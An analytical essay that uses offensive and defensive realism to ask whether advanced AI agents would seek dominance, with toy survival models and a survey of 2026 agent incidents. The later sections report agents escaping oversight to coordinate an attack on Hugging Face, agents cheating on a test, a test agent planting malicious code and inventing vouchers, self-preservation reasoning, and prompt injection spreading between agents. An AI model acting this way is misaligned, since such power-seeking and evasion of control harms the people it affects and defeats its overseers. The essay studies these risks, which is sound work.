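# Offensive and defensive realism as models of how advanced AI agents would act

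## What do offensive and defensive realists disagree about?

Offensive realism and defensive realism are theories of international relations that differ on how much power states seek when no higher government protects them. Advanced AI agents without a common protector might likewise try to dominate one another, or they might stop seeking power once they were reasonably safe. Which they would do affects whether to worry more about conflict caused by mutual fear or about aggression that nobody deters.

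Both theories belong to realism, which Hans Morgenthau introduced to international relations in the 1940s. Morgenthau believed that states struggle for power because people naturally want to dominate others. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz attributed the struggle to the situation states are in rather than to human nature. John Mearsheimer kept that kind of explanation in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) but drew a much grimmer conclusion. In *Mearsheimer's World* (2002), a review essay on the book, Snyder notes that Mearsheimer cast Waltz as the leading defensive realist and his main target.

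### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Realists of both kinds start from anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above the agents that can protect them or enforce their agreements. The word does not imply disorder, as Mearsheimer tells his students in a profile on the website of CNAS (2012), a Washington think tank. Two neighbours, A and B, may live quietly on opposite banks of a river for years, each content to keep what it has. But if B's guards cross the river one night, A has nobody to call. Mearsheimer calls this the "9-1-1" problem, after the American emergency number, in *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, an essay in The National Interest.

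In such a place, A's safety depends on its relative power, meaning its capabilities compared with B's. A hundred guards are plenty against fifty but of little use against a thousand. So a gain for B can make A less safe even when A has lost nothing.

Now suppose that A grows nervous and builds boats to patrol the river. The boats can also carry guards across it, so B is less safe, although A has no hostile intent. B then builds boats too. This is the security dilemma, in which what one agent does to protect itself makes others less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrated it with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that large inevitably threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies.

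Jervis analysed the problem with the Stag Hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but nobody wants to be the only one who does. In the river example, each side likes mutual restraint best, then being armed while the other is not, then both being armed, and finally being unarmed while the other is armed. Give these outcomes the invented values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Restraint is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A does better by holding back if p is above one half. But if being caught unarmed would mean destruction, worth −10 instead of 1, A should hold back only if p is above 12/13, or about 92%. Raising the harm from a mistake can therefore be enough to make two peaceful agents arm, even if neither becomes greedier.

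The numbers are illustrative, but the point is Jervis's. He thought that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else, and that states which can survive a betrayal are freer to wait and see. He added that even if B is plainly content today, it cannot bind itself to stay that way, because leaders and their aims change. The simple game leaves out this difficulty.

### The offence-defence balance

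The severity of the security dilemma depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Jervis split this into two questions, one about cost and one about timing.

The question about cost is how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar that the other side spends on forces fit for attack. If the figure is fifty cents and A spends an extra $100, B can restore its safety with $50, A can answer that with $25, and the increases shrink toward zero, totalling $200. If the figure is $1.20, the increases go from $100 to $120 to $144 and keep growing. Both neighbours can therefore be safe at once if defence is cheap enough. Jervis made this argument without these figures.

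The question about timing is whether, with the forces already in place, it is better to strike first or to wait and be attacked. When striking first is better, a crisis is dangerous even between agents that both prefer peace, because each knows the other is tempted to attack. Agents can also start a war because they wrongly believe that striking first is better. Jervis thought Europe's leaders believed this in 1914, but trenches and machine guns gave the defender an enormous advantage. He argued that armies aware of this would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

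It also matters whether anyone can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A wall along A's bank is clearly defensive, but a boat could be meant for an attack or for something harmless. Jervis combined this distinction with whether attack or defence has the advantage to describe four possible worlds. In the worst, attack has the advantage and preparations for it look like preparations for defence, so even peaceful states behave like aggressors. If attack has the advantage but the preparations look different, aggression is still possible, though its targets get some warning. If defence has the advantage but the preparations look alike, the security dilemma persists in a milder form, and Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to this. In the safest world, defence has the advantage and defensive preparations are easy to recognise. He thought nuclear weapons worked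 much like strong defences as long as each side could retaliate, because an attacker would be destroying itself.

### Mearsheimer's five assumptions and his conclusion

Mearsheimer's case for offensive realism rests on five assumptions, which Snyder lists from the 2001 book:

1. The system is anarchic.
2. Great powers have some capability to attack one another.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions.
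4. Survival is each state's primary goal.
5. States are rational.

Together, the assumptions on this list lead states to act aggressively, even though the list doesn't include a desire to conquer other states. State A fears state B because B may be hostile and has the means to do harm. Nobody will rescue A, so it must protect itself, and the stronger it is compared with B, the less likely B is to attack. Mearsheimer argues that A cannot tell how much stronger it needs to be, partly because such margins are hard to estimate and partly because a margin that is enough today may not be enough in twenty years. The surest protection is to become the hegemon, his term for the only great power in a system. A therefore looks for chances to gain power at B's expense and stops only when it has no rivals left.

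Offensive realism is the theory that agents under anarchy try to gain as much relative power as they can, with dominance as the goal. Mearsheimer's version is more qualified than his reputation suggests. He argues that great powers expand when the benefits exceed the costs, and wait for a better moment when a rival blocks them. He considers world domination practically impossible unless one state gains enough nuclear superiority to devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation, so the realistic goal is to dominate one's own region. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) still treats great-power competition as endemic, and according to a summary in India's World, he calls the search for security "hardwired into the international system".

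### Waltz's contrary conclusion

Waltz began with almost the same premises as Mearsheimer. *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer, 2009) reduces Waltz's theory to two premises, that states live under anarchy and that their primary motive is to survive. Waltz agreed that such states care a great deal about relative power and would like to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals. But he thought that a state's first concern is to keep its position, and that a sensible state stops seeking power once it has what he called an "appropriate" amount.

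His reason was that others react. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1989), Waltz described power as a possibly useful means and argued that a state runs risks when it has too much as well as too little. If A keeps adding boats after it is safe, B will arm further, and other settlements along the river will start siding with B. Realists call this balancing, which means resisting a threatening power. A may end up with more boats but less security than when it started. Waltz wrote that in international politics "success leads to failure". Defensive realism is therefore the theory that agents under anarchy usually do best with enough power to be secure, because seeking more provokes resistance.

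Snyder restates the disagreement in economic terms. He treats security as the probability that nobody will violate a state's core interests over some reasonable period. Each addition to a state's power raises that probability a little, and the state should keep adding power until the burden of the next addition outweighs the benefit. Waltz thinks states reach that point well short of hegemony. Mearsheimer appears to think they may never reach it, because a state with a marked lead can make further gains more easily. Snyder calls Waltz's states satisficers, which settle for enough, and Mearsheimer's maximizers. He suspects that Mearsheimer's more aggressive conclusion needs an extra premise about how highly states value security, and he finds it ironic that two theorists who explain behaviour by circumstances should differ most over what states want.

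They also differ over rationality. Mearsheimer assumes that states are rational, while Waltz declined to assume this and relied on selection instead, arguing that states that follow successful practices tend to rise and others tend to fall behind. Mearsheimer reads Waltz's theory as implying that clever states would cause little trouble, and that much of the conflict in history comes from leaders who ignored the logic of the balance of power, whereas in his own theory clever states are the ones that conquer.

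The two camps therefore explain the same wars differently. Rendall (2022) observes that defensive realists often attribute risky aggression to ideas or domestic politics, whereas offensive realists have a simpler explanation, that expansion often makes a state safer. Defensive realists see Germany's attempts to dominate Europe as foolish and their failure as predictable, while Mearsheimer calls them calculated risks that nearly succeeded.

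Their disagreement is hard to settle with historical evidence. Mearsheimer tested his theory on six great powers, and Snyder points out that four of them (Japan, Germany, the Soviet Union and Italy) were about the most aggressive he could have picked. Mearsheimer also explains Germany's quiet decades after 1871 by saying it was waiting until it was strong enough. Snyder objects that one could say this of any peaceful state, which would make the theory impossible to disprove.

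### Spirals and failures of deterrence

Besides deciding how much power to gather, A has to decide how to respond when B gathers some. Suppose B launches twenty new boats. A can threaten B, or it can reassure B and offer concessions. The wiser response depends on why B built the boats.

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) sets out the two possibilities as rival models of how wars begin. In the spiral model, conflict arises when agents that want only security mistake each other's defensive steps for aggression. If so, a threat from A will confirm B's fears and bring more boats, so A should reassure B. In the deterrence model, conflict arises when an aggressor believes that others lack the strength or will to resist. If B is such an aggressor, a concession from A will confirm that belief and bring further demands, so A should stand firm.

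According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the spiral and deterrence models have a similar form. Both explain war by a government's mistaken belief that its policy will make the other side comply. The government relies too much on threats in a spiral, and too much on concessions in a failure of deterrence. The notes add that either policy would work in some cases and neither would in others, but that often one works while the other makes things worse. Neither policy is therefore the safe choice in every case.

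Jervis's 1978 article has an example of each error. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that the NATO treaty gave no innocent country cause for alarm, and he suggested that any country which felt threatened by it must have a guilty conscience. Someone who reasons this way will take every frightened reaction as proof of bad intent, which feeds the spiral. Britain made the opposite error in the 1930s. Its leaders had concluded that skilful conciliation could have prevented the First World War, and they were so wary of provoking a Germany that might be merely insecure that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

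Rational actors can fall into a spiral. Glaser (1997) argues in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the security dilemma gives the spiral model a rational foundation: if A's boats serve equally well for patrol and for attack, B has good reason to worry about them whatever A says. A set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception fuels, and calls those that come from real competition for security "tragic spirals". Tragic spirals are close to what Mearsheimer describes, because his great powers have good reason to fear one another.

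### Three kinds of agent

The spiral model describes frightened agents and the deterrence model describes ambitious ones, but Mearsheimer's states are both frightened and aggressive. I use three labels to distinguish these cases. The labels are not Mearsheimer's or Waltz's, but each corresponds to something in the literature.

A restrained security seeker, such as one of Waltz's sensible states, wants only safety and stops gathering power when it has enough. A security-driven expansionist also wants only safety but concludes that it must dominate to get it. A greedy agent, such as one of Morgenthau's states with their urge to dominate, would expand even if it were perfectly safe, because it wants land, wealth, glory or the spread of a creed.

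The three types would respond differently if an unbreakable wall appeared along the river between A and B, with a gate that only A could open. If A were a restrained security seeker, it would dismiss some of its guards. If it were a security-driven expansionist, it would abandon its plans to take B's land, since B could no longer hurt it. If it were greedy, it would open the gate and attack, which would now be easier because the wall would protect it from retaliation.

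Mearsheimer's states expand for security, but readers often think they expand out of greed, partly because he writes that "great powers have aggressive intentions". In the same passage he says that their ultimate motive is simply to survive, and he rejects Morgenthau's appeal to a human appetite for power. The two motives are also easy to confuse because, when defence alone can't make a state secure, a state that seeks security acts the same way as a greedy one. Snyder remarks that a state expanding for security may be virtually indistinguishable, while it is expanding, from one seeking its own aggrandizement. Jervis gives the example of France in 1799, whose government wanted only to keep what the Revolution had already won but believed that it had to go on the offensive to do so.

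Whether a security seeker shows restraint or expands can depend on its circumstances. Jervis holds that when commitments, strategy or technology leave expansion as the only route to security, states that are content with what they have must act like aggressors. They would give up the chance to expand in return for a guarantee of safety, but under anarchy nobody can offer one, so they expand anyway. Protection, if someone could provide it, might therefore change the behaviour of such a state, but it would not restrain a greedy one and might even embolden it. The same should hold for AI agents, though this is an inference from the theories, since neither Jervis nor Mearsheimer was writing about machines.

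Offensive and defensive realism are least useful for explaining greedy agents. Randall Schweller, another realist, charged that Waltz's theory has a "status-quo bias", and in 1994 he called on the field to bring back the revisionist state, one that wants to change the existing order. Snyder largely agrees. Waltz allowed that such states exist but, beyond warning that too much power provokes resistance, said almost nothing about what drives them. Mearsheimer took up the complaint and made revisionists central to his theory, but his are motivated by fear, while Schweller's have goals besides security. Mearsheimer holds that great powers pursue other goals only where these do not conflict with the demands of power and security. Snyder considers this overemphasis on power and security the main weakness of Mearsheimer's book. His counterexample is France after 1871, which wanted Alsace-Lorraine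 back from Germany largely for reasons that had little to do with the province's military value.

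## Does fear alone make a rational agent seek all the power it can get?

Mearsheimer's case for offensive realism does not depend on any state being greedy. In *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), an interview by Ken Booth, Nicholas Wheeler and Michael Williams, he says that even if all the great powers were content with the world as it is, they would still have to compete and might still go to war. If this reasoning is sound, two AI agents with no wish to harm each other could likewise end up fighting for dominance.

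### The argument step by step

Applied to the neighbours A and B, the argument runs roughly like this (the numbering is not Mearsheimer's):

1. Nobody will protect A. B can hurt it, and A cannot be sure that B never will.
2. A wants above all to survive, and it thinks ahead.
3. A should therefore plan as if B were hostile.
4. The stronger A is compared with B, the safer A is.
5. A cannot tell how much strength would be enough, so dominance would be the safest position.
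6. A should therefore try to become dominant, taking any good opportunity to gain power at B's expense.

The first two steps contain all five of Mearsheimer's assumptions, and every later step adds to them. A can be unsure about B and still think B is probably harmless, so planning for hostility requires more than uncertainty. Strength makes A safer only if B doesn't respond in a way that cancels the gain. Dominance is the safest position only if A has no other reliable protection, such as a wall that works however many guards B has. According to *The Best Defense*, The National Interest's review of Mearsheimer's book, defensive realists expect states to stop well short of hegemony where geography, technology or social organisation favours the defender. Even if dominance would make A safe, pursuing it might be very dangerous.

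The argument also depends more on thinking ahead than it seems to. *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism* (Clarkson, 2025) argues that anarchy alone does not make agents compete for security, even if they want to survive and can harm one another. They must also be aware that they persist through time, or they could not worry about what others will intend later. Clarkson takes the point from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who imagined early humans living alone and in peace, without language and so without that worry. Mearsheimer's states do look ahead, since he counts attention to long-term consequences as part of being rational. But the five assumptions don't specify how far ahead they look, which matters a good deal.

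### Should A assume the worst?

In the interview, Mearsheimer says that leaders have little choice but to assume the worst about other great powers, because nobody will rescue them if they guess wrong. When his interviewers suggest that he jumps from saying leaders are uncertain to saying aggression is rational, he accepts the description. Mearsheimer (2025) adds in *War and International Politics* that the danger need not be large, because people worry constantly about even a small chance of violence when the consequences would be so horrible.

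Shiping Tang, another scholar of international relations, objected in 2008 that assuming the worst is a sixth assumption, which does not follow from the other five. He seems to be right. Anarchy explains why a mistake about B would be dangerous, which gives A a reason to take precautions but not to believe that B is hostile. People insure their houses against fire without expecting them to burn down. A failed attempt at dominance could also destroy A, so an agent that fears small chances of destruction should fear making the attempt too.

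Mearsheimer could defend a weaker version of this step. In the game based on Jervis's analysis, when wrongly trusting B meant destruction, A did better to arm unless it was about 92% sure that B would hold back. A can therefore be very wary without assuming the worst about B. But evidence about B matters in this version, because enough reassuring evidence could raise A's confidence above 92%.

Scholars disagree about whether A can get such evidence. Sebastian Rosato, whom Mearsheimer cites on the point, argues in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) that great powers routinely lack it. Rivals can't inspect intentions in a leader's mind, so A has to infer them from what B says and does, most of which is consistent with both good and bad intentions. For example, a peaceful B would sign a treaty, but so might a hostile B that needed time to prepare.

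Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd hold that A can still learn about B's motives from an action that a hostile B would lose more by taking than a peaceful B would. A learns nothing from a promise, because either kind of B could make one just as easily. But if B breaks up the boats it would need for an attack, A has some evidence that B is peaceful, because a hostile B would value those boats far more. Kydd concludes in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that states which want only security can usually find ways to show it. Glaser had argued in *Realists as Optimists* (1994) that arming is also risky, since a state may lose the arms race it starts, so a self-interested state will sometimes do better to cooperate.

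An essay on the website E-IR gives the example of Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, who flew to Jerusalem in 1977. The visit was unpopular in Egypt, and Sadat would have looked incompetent if Israel had not responded. He might still have been preparing an attack, but going back on peace after such an unpopular visit would have been extremely risky for him. Egypt and Israel had fought five wars since 1945, and a lasting peace followed the visit.

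A can change its behaviour without being certain that B is peaceful. Suppose A starts with even odds that B is peaceful. B then does something that a peaceful B would do 80% of the time and a hostile B only 20% of the time. A should now be 80% sure that B is peaceful, and about 94% sure after a second, independent sign of the same strength. If a peaceful B would hold back, that is just enough for A to hold back too. These figures are invented, but a few gestures that a hostile agent would be unlikely to make could persuade A to hold back even where one mistake would be fatal.

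Mearsheimer doubts that B can make such gestures, because he thinks it almost impossible to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones. The most convincing gestures may also be the most dangerous for a frightened agent to make. In the 1980s some European experts proposed that NATO adopt a "defensive defense", with forces so immobile that they could hardly invade anyone. Such forces might well have reassured Moscow, but Mearsheimer argues that they could not have stopped a Soviet offensive, and NATO never seriously pursued the idea.

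He also argues, like Jervis, that even a perfect signal would show only what B intends now. The United States and China were allies against Japan in 1945 and enemies within five years. In the example above, if a peaceful B has a 1% chance of turning hostile each year, A's confidence that B is peaceful falls from 94% to about 85% after a decade, which is below the level A needs. Mearsheimer concludes that A should take any advantage it can get, so that it won't later regret missing the chance.

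The worry about the future is reasonable, but it doesn't justify such a general rule. A can keep watching B during those ten years, and it needs enough warning to respond. A can safely wait if B would take five years to build an invasion fleet and A could answer it in two, but not if B could destroy A overnight with weapons that nobody had noticed. Uncertainty about future intentions therefore supports offensive realism mainly where threats can appear faster than defenders can respond.

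Western Europe is a possible test of whether states can ever trust one another. Mearsheimer's interviewers suggest that France and Germany have changed so much that neither fears the other. He answers that American troops keep the peace there, which in effect gives Europeans a protector that most states lack under anarchy. He says he would accept that his theory was wrong if the troops left and things were much the same ten years later, but they have not left.

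Snyder also objects that if all of Mearsheimer's great powers are looking for chances to expand, they aren't in a security dilemma. In a security dilemma, peaceful agents fear attacks that nobody intends, but these powers' fears are correct. Mearsheimer thinks this is a mistake, because his theory starts with states that may be entirely content and then derives their aggression. Both points can hold, and they affect how much A can learn from B's actions. If frightened agents expand at every good chance, expansion doesn't reveal whether B is frightened or greedy. But if frightened agents usually hold back, an agent that seizes territory is probably greedy, and one that passes up an easy conquest probably isn't.

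### Being dominant and trying to become dominant

Jonathan Kirshner, a realist critic of Mearsheimer, pointed out in 2012 that a great power should ask not only whether it would be safer as the hegemon, but also "If I make a bid for hegemony, will I be more likely to survive?" (quoted in E-IR).

Most bids for regional hegemony have failed. Mearsheimer counts five, by Napoleonic France, Germany under Wilhelm II, Nazi Germany, Imperial Japan and the United States, and only the American bid succeeded. He concedes that this success rate is not impressive but thinks it shows that success is possible. The E-IR essay adds that his list from 1990 also included the Habsburg Empire under Charles V, Spain under Philip II and France under Louis XIV, which would make the rate one in eight.

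The American success also owed much to unusual conditions. No neighbour was strong enough to resist, and the European powers were too busy with one another to do much to stop it. In 1803 France sold the United States the Louisiana territory, which doubled the country's size, because keeping it would have weakened France against its European rivals.

Mearsheimer gives a more encouraging figure, saying that states win about 60% of the wars they start. But a bid for hegemony usually takes several wars. According to the E-IR essay, Napoleonic France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan each won more wars than they lost, and then lost everything. If each war has an independent 60% chance of success, the chance of winning three in a row is about 22%, and five in a row about 8%.

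These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because a state cannot reliably estimate its own chances from five or eight cases in very different settings. Failure also does not always mean destruction. Louis XIV's France survived its failed bid, and Germany recovered from its defeat in 1918 quickly enough to try again within a generation.

Mearsheimer's main answer is that states bid for dominance only when conditions favour them, in which case the poor average record of such bids is weak evidence about a well-chosen one. His own judgements fit this rule. He opposed the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 because he was almost certain it would end in a debacle and thought Saddam Hussein was easy to contain. But in 1990 he wrote, in a line Snyder quotes, that the costs of expansion usually exceed the benefits before a state achieves domination. If so, a rational agent that wants only safety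 should usually stop somewhere short of domination, and much of the time it would behave like one of Waltz's states. However, if it were already fairly safe and could gain more power while losing little, only Mearsheimer's theory predicts that it would do so.

One of Mearsheimer's best-known predictions is hard to reconcile with his answer. In his essay for The National Interest, he expects China to try to dominate Asia if its economy keeps growing, and the United States and most of China's neighbours to resist. The E-IR essay calls a Chinese bid under those conditions suicidal. Waltz could blame such a bid on foolish leaders, but Mearsheimer admits in the interview that his own theory can't accommodate much foolish behaviour, especially in prominent cases. His theory therefore requires the German and Japanese bids to have been reasonable gambles. They may have been reasonable even though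 they failed, but their failure leaves him with only one successful bid to cite.

### How a long future changes the decision

A simple model illustrates what the decision depends on. Suppose that agent A cares only about surviving the next T years. If it shows restraint, it runs a constant risk h of being destroyed each year, so its chance of surviving all T years is (1 − h)^T. If it bids for dominance, it either succeeds, with probability q, and is perfectly safe from then on, or fails and is destroyed at once. A should therefore bid if q is greater than (1 − h)^T.

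Suppose h is 1%. If A looks 50 years ahead, it should bid only if its chance of success is above about 60%, because restraint will probably keep it alive that long. If it looks 500 years ahead, a chance of less than 1% is enough, because restraint will almost certainly fail at some point in that time. With a one-in-five chance of success, like that of the bidders on Mearsheimer's list, A should bid only if it looks more than about 160 years ahead. Few governments plan that far ahead. An AI agent with no natural lifespan might, and if so, offensive realism could fit it better than it fits states. This inference from the arithmetic depends on the rest of the model being right.

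The model leaves out many factors, most of which favour restraint. The table gives the chance of success A would need under several variations, each changing one feature of the basic model.

| Version of the model | T = 50 years | T = 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version, with h = 1% | 60% | 0.7% |
| Half of failed bids leave A alive, still facing h = 1% | 43% | 0.3% |
| Restraint brings h down to 0.1% | 95% | 61% |
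| A yearly risk of 0.5% remains after victory | 78% | 8% |
| A wants to live through as many of the T years as possible | 78% | 20% |

All these versions make A choose between bidding now and never bidding, but A could also wait. Suppose its chance of success is 20% today and will be 40% in thirty years. If it waits, it has a 74% chance of surviving long enough to try, and therefore a 30% chance of succeeding overall, which is better than bidding now. During those thirty years A would look content, so an observer could easily mistake it for a restrained security seeker. If A instead expects its chances to shrink because B is growing faster, it has a reason to act early. Realists call a war fought for that reason preventive. A long horizon therefore makes A more likely to bid at some point, but not necessarily soon.

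The possibility of lowering h weakens the offensive conclusion most. Over 500 years, cutting the yearly risk to a tenth raises the chance of success that A needs to justify a bid from under 1% to 61%. If the risk keeps shrinking, a bid with poor odds may not be justified however far ahead A looks. For example, if h starts at 1% and each year is 2% smaller than the year before, A has about a 61% chance of surviving for ever, so it should refuse any bid with worse odds.

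Waltz, like Jervis, thought nuclear weapons could lower the risk in this way. Craig (2025), in *The normative problem of nuclear war*, argues that Mearsheimer must reject Waltz's view if his theory is to remain relevant. Mearsheimer grants that war is especially unlikely between great powers whose arsenals could survive a first strike. But he thinks such powers could still fight a conventional war, or use a few nuclear weapons to gain an advantage in bargaining. That leaves a small yearly risk, which adds up over centuries.

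Alliances and agreements may also reduce h. Snyder faults Mearsheimer for overlooking that an alliance can substitute for expansion and take fewer resources. Tang objects that Mearsheimer's states look very far ahead when they prepare for conflict but only a short way ahead when they consider cooperation. The model supports his objection, because cutting h from 1% to 0.1% raises A's chance of lasting 50 years by about 35 percentage points and its chance of lasting 500 years by about 60. A longer horizon therefore gives an agent more reason to work for a lasting peace as well as more reason to want dominance.

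A's chance of success may also fall once it starts to bid. Snyder notes that seizing territory, unlike buying weapons, takes something from others and strongly suggests that the taker will want more. A's first conquest could therefore make the next one harder. If A fails and survives, its neighbours will probably be more hostile than before, so the second row of the table makes bidding look better than it is.

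Winning might not make A safe either. In Mearsheimer's theory, a state that dominates its own region still worries that a rival will come to dominate another region, and works to prevent it. If A faced the same yearly risk after winning as it would under restraint, even certain success would not justify a bid.

In the last row of the table, A values each year it survives. In the basic version, perishing in year 499 is no better than perishing tomorrow, so A will stake everything on a tiny chance of reaching the end. Once A values each year, it needs a chance of about 20% before it risks the century or so that restraint would give it on average. Snyder makes a related complaint when he compares Mearsheimer's states to Arnold Wolfers's "hysterical Caesars", rulers whose fear drives them to chase absolute security. Mearsheimer replies to doubts of this kind that a state cannot prosper if it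 does not survive. That is true, but surviving in the distant future need not outweigh everything an agent could have before then. Two agents in the same danger could therefore choose differently, because one cares only about lasting to the end and the other also values the years before it.

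## Are AI agents placed as states are?

Fear can push AI agents toward dominance only if their circumstances resemble those of states. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) that AI systems could face the same pressure as states to seek power, although the conditions for it may not always hold.

### Hendrycks's argument

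Hendrycks starts from structural realism, the family of theories that explain power-seeking by the situation states are in. Its two main conditions, as he gives them, are that agents live in a "self-help" system, his term for anarchy, and that they put self-preservation above every other goal. He adds three lesser conditions: agents can harm one another, they are rational and don't discount the future too steeply, and they cannot be sure of one another's intentions. The list is close to Mearsheimer's, but it addresses how steeply agents discount the future, which Mearsheimer's assumptions leave vague.

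Hendrycks expects many AIs to preserve themselves, because an AI that no longer exists cannot pursue its other goals. He then describes four situations in which an AI would have no protector:

1. The AI operates outside the control of any company or government. It may have no legal rights, so it has to see to its own security.
2. The AI takes part in crime. Asking the authorities for help would put it at risk, so it gathers power as a crime syndicate does.
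3. The AI's protector collapses. A competitor might destroy the company that runs it, or a world war or a very lethal pandemic might leave no stable authority. The AI might then break out of its servers and spread across the internet.
4. The AI advises political leaders or helps to run a military, and seeks power for the same reasons that states do.

An AI in one of these situations could build up its own strength or weaken other agents that might threaten it. Hendrycks distinguishes seeking power from seeking dominance, and does not conclude that the AI would try to dominate them. Like Waltz, he expects many states to stop short of dominance. Whether a state goes further depends on the offence-defence balance and on what the state believes that balance to be. A state that overrates its offensive strength is more likely to expand.

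His remedies address these conditions. Research on transparency could let AIs verify one another's intentions, and research on control could let them commit credibly not to attack. Better shared defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons would make dominance harder to achieve, so an AI that still wanted power would have less reason to seek total power.

Waltz could accept all five of Hendrycks's conditions, so the argument alone cannot rule out that an AI meeting them would be a restrained security seeker. The fourth condition also differs from the others, because a state has no protector, while an AI has the state to protect it.

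### Who would protect an AI agent?

An agent that a company runs under the law does not operate under anarchy. If a rival's agent breaks into the company's servers, the company can disconnect them, restore its agent from a backup, call the police and sue. Authorities can also take legal action against the company whose agents do the damage. *AI Agents Already Escaped Their Cages* (Coleman, 2026), a newsletter post, reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had publicly disclosed 27 of those cases.

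But the law protects such an agent only as the company's property, and the company can retrain or delete it at any time. If the agent cared about its survival, it would have most to fear from the company, which is also its protector. Realist theories barely cover this kind of relationship, which is closer to that between a subject and a ruler than to that between two states.

Agents outside anyone's control would fit the theories better, and the evidence on whether they exist changed during 2026. In February, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), agents could not yet operate autonomously for long. They lost track of lengthy tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power for copies of themselves. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied whether agents inside four leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents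 that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. In late June, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) still reported that nobody had confirmed a real case of lost control.

The largest incident came to light soon afterwards. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a difficult cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not sanctioned. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's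 *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Cotra reports more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. She had expected to find a few escaped agents leaving each other notes.

These agents were out of control only in a limited sense, since OpenAI had started them, was paying for their computing power, and had set the test they were trying to cheat on. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist quoted in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), blames lax security and says the agents did what their training had taught them to do. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking out of test environments and into other people's systems, which AI agents have done, from a full escape, which remains hypothetical.

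To escape fully, an agent would have to support itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) treats agents that pay for their own operation as a near-term possibility, but grants that today's agents depend on computing power that humans supply. *OpenLife* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent named sami, left to run largely on its own, compiled its essays into a short book and sold a copy to a stranger for $5 on day 85. This was the first money any agent in the project had earned outside an assigned task.

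Even an agent with an income would need somewhere to run. Bollinger and colleagues point out that a highly capable agent must send each step of its reasoning through one of a small number of cloud providers, any of which could cut it off. Such an agent would be more like a fugitive than a state with its own territory. A state can deter attackers by displaying its strength, but an agent that did so would risk getting caught. As long as hiding was safer, even an agent that wanted dominance would have reason to keep its power small or hidden.

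That dependence may weaken. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. The British government's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. An escaped agent built on such a model could run without the big providers if it found hardware elsewhere. Ortutay reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Escaped agents could also already exist without anyone having noticed. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

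The Hugging Face incident fits the analogy poorly in another way, because the agents on the message board cooperated even though no authority enforced agreements among them. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the board passed its work to a better-resourced successor when its computing budget ran low, and the successor assigned jobs to the others. The agents all came from one company and were attempting the same kind of test, so they had little to compete over. The episode illustrates that anarchy leads to rivalry only among agents that have something to fear from one another, and agents with conflicting aims might have behaved differently.

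Agents acting for rival states come closest to the world that Waltz and Mearsheimer describe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) notes that AI agents already recommend actions to commanders in battle. It also argues that making each agent faithful to its own side is not enough to prevent conflict if the sides' interests diverge. Suppose that states A and B each rely on a loyal AI adviser. The security dilemma can operate even if neither adviser cares about its own survival, because each serves a state that cares about its own. If A's adviser recommends expansion, it may be trying to make A secure. In that case, a guarantee of A's safety should change its advice, but a guarantee of the adviser's own safety would not.

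### Can AI agents harm one another?

This condition has the clearest support. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documented ten substantial vulnerabilities in a two-week investigation of autonomous agents. Agents can also attack. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. According to AISI's account, quoted by Techdirt, the agent also sent files meant to persuade real people, "or their own AI coding tools", to run harmful code. The agent was therefore trying to subvert other agents, though apparently to reach its goal and not because it feared them.

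AI agents may differ from states in how they can be attacked. An army must defeat or bribe its neighbour's guards, whereas an attacker can sometimes take over an AI agent by planting instructions in the text it reads. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that such instructions could spread from agent to agent. If they did, a successful attack would add to the attacker's forces as well as reduce the victim's, and an early lead could grow quickly. That would support Mearsheimer's view that gains in power make further gains easier. Commanding many agents of the same kind is also risky, because one set of planted instructions might let an attacker take over all of them.

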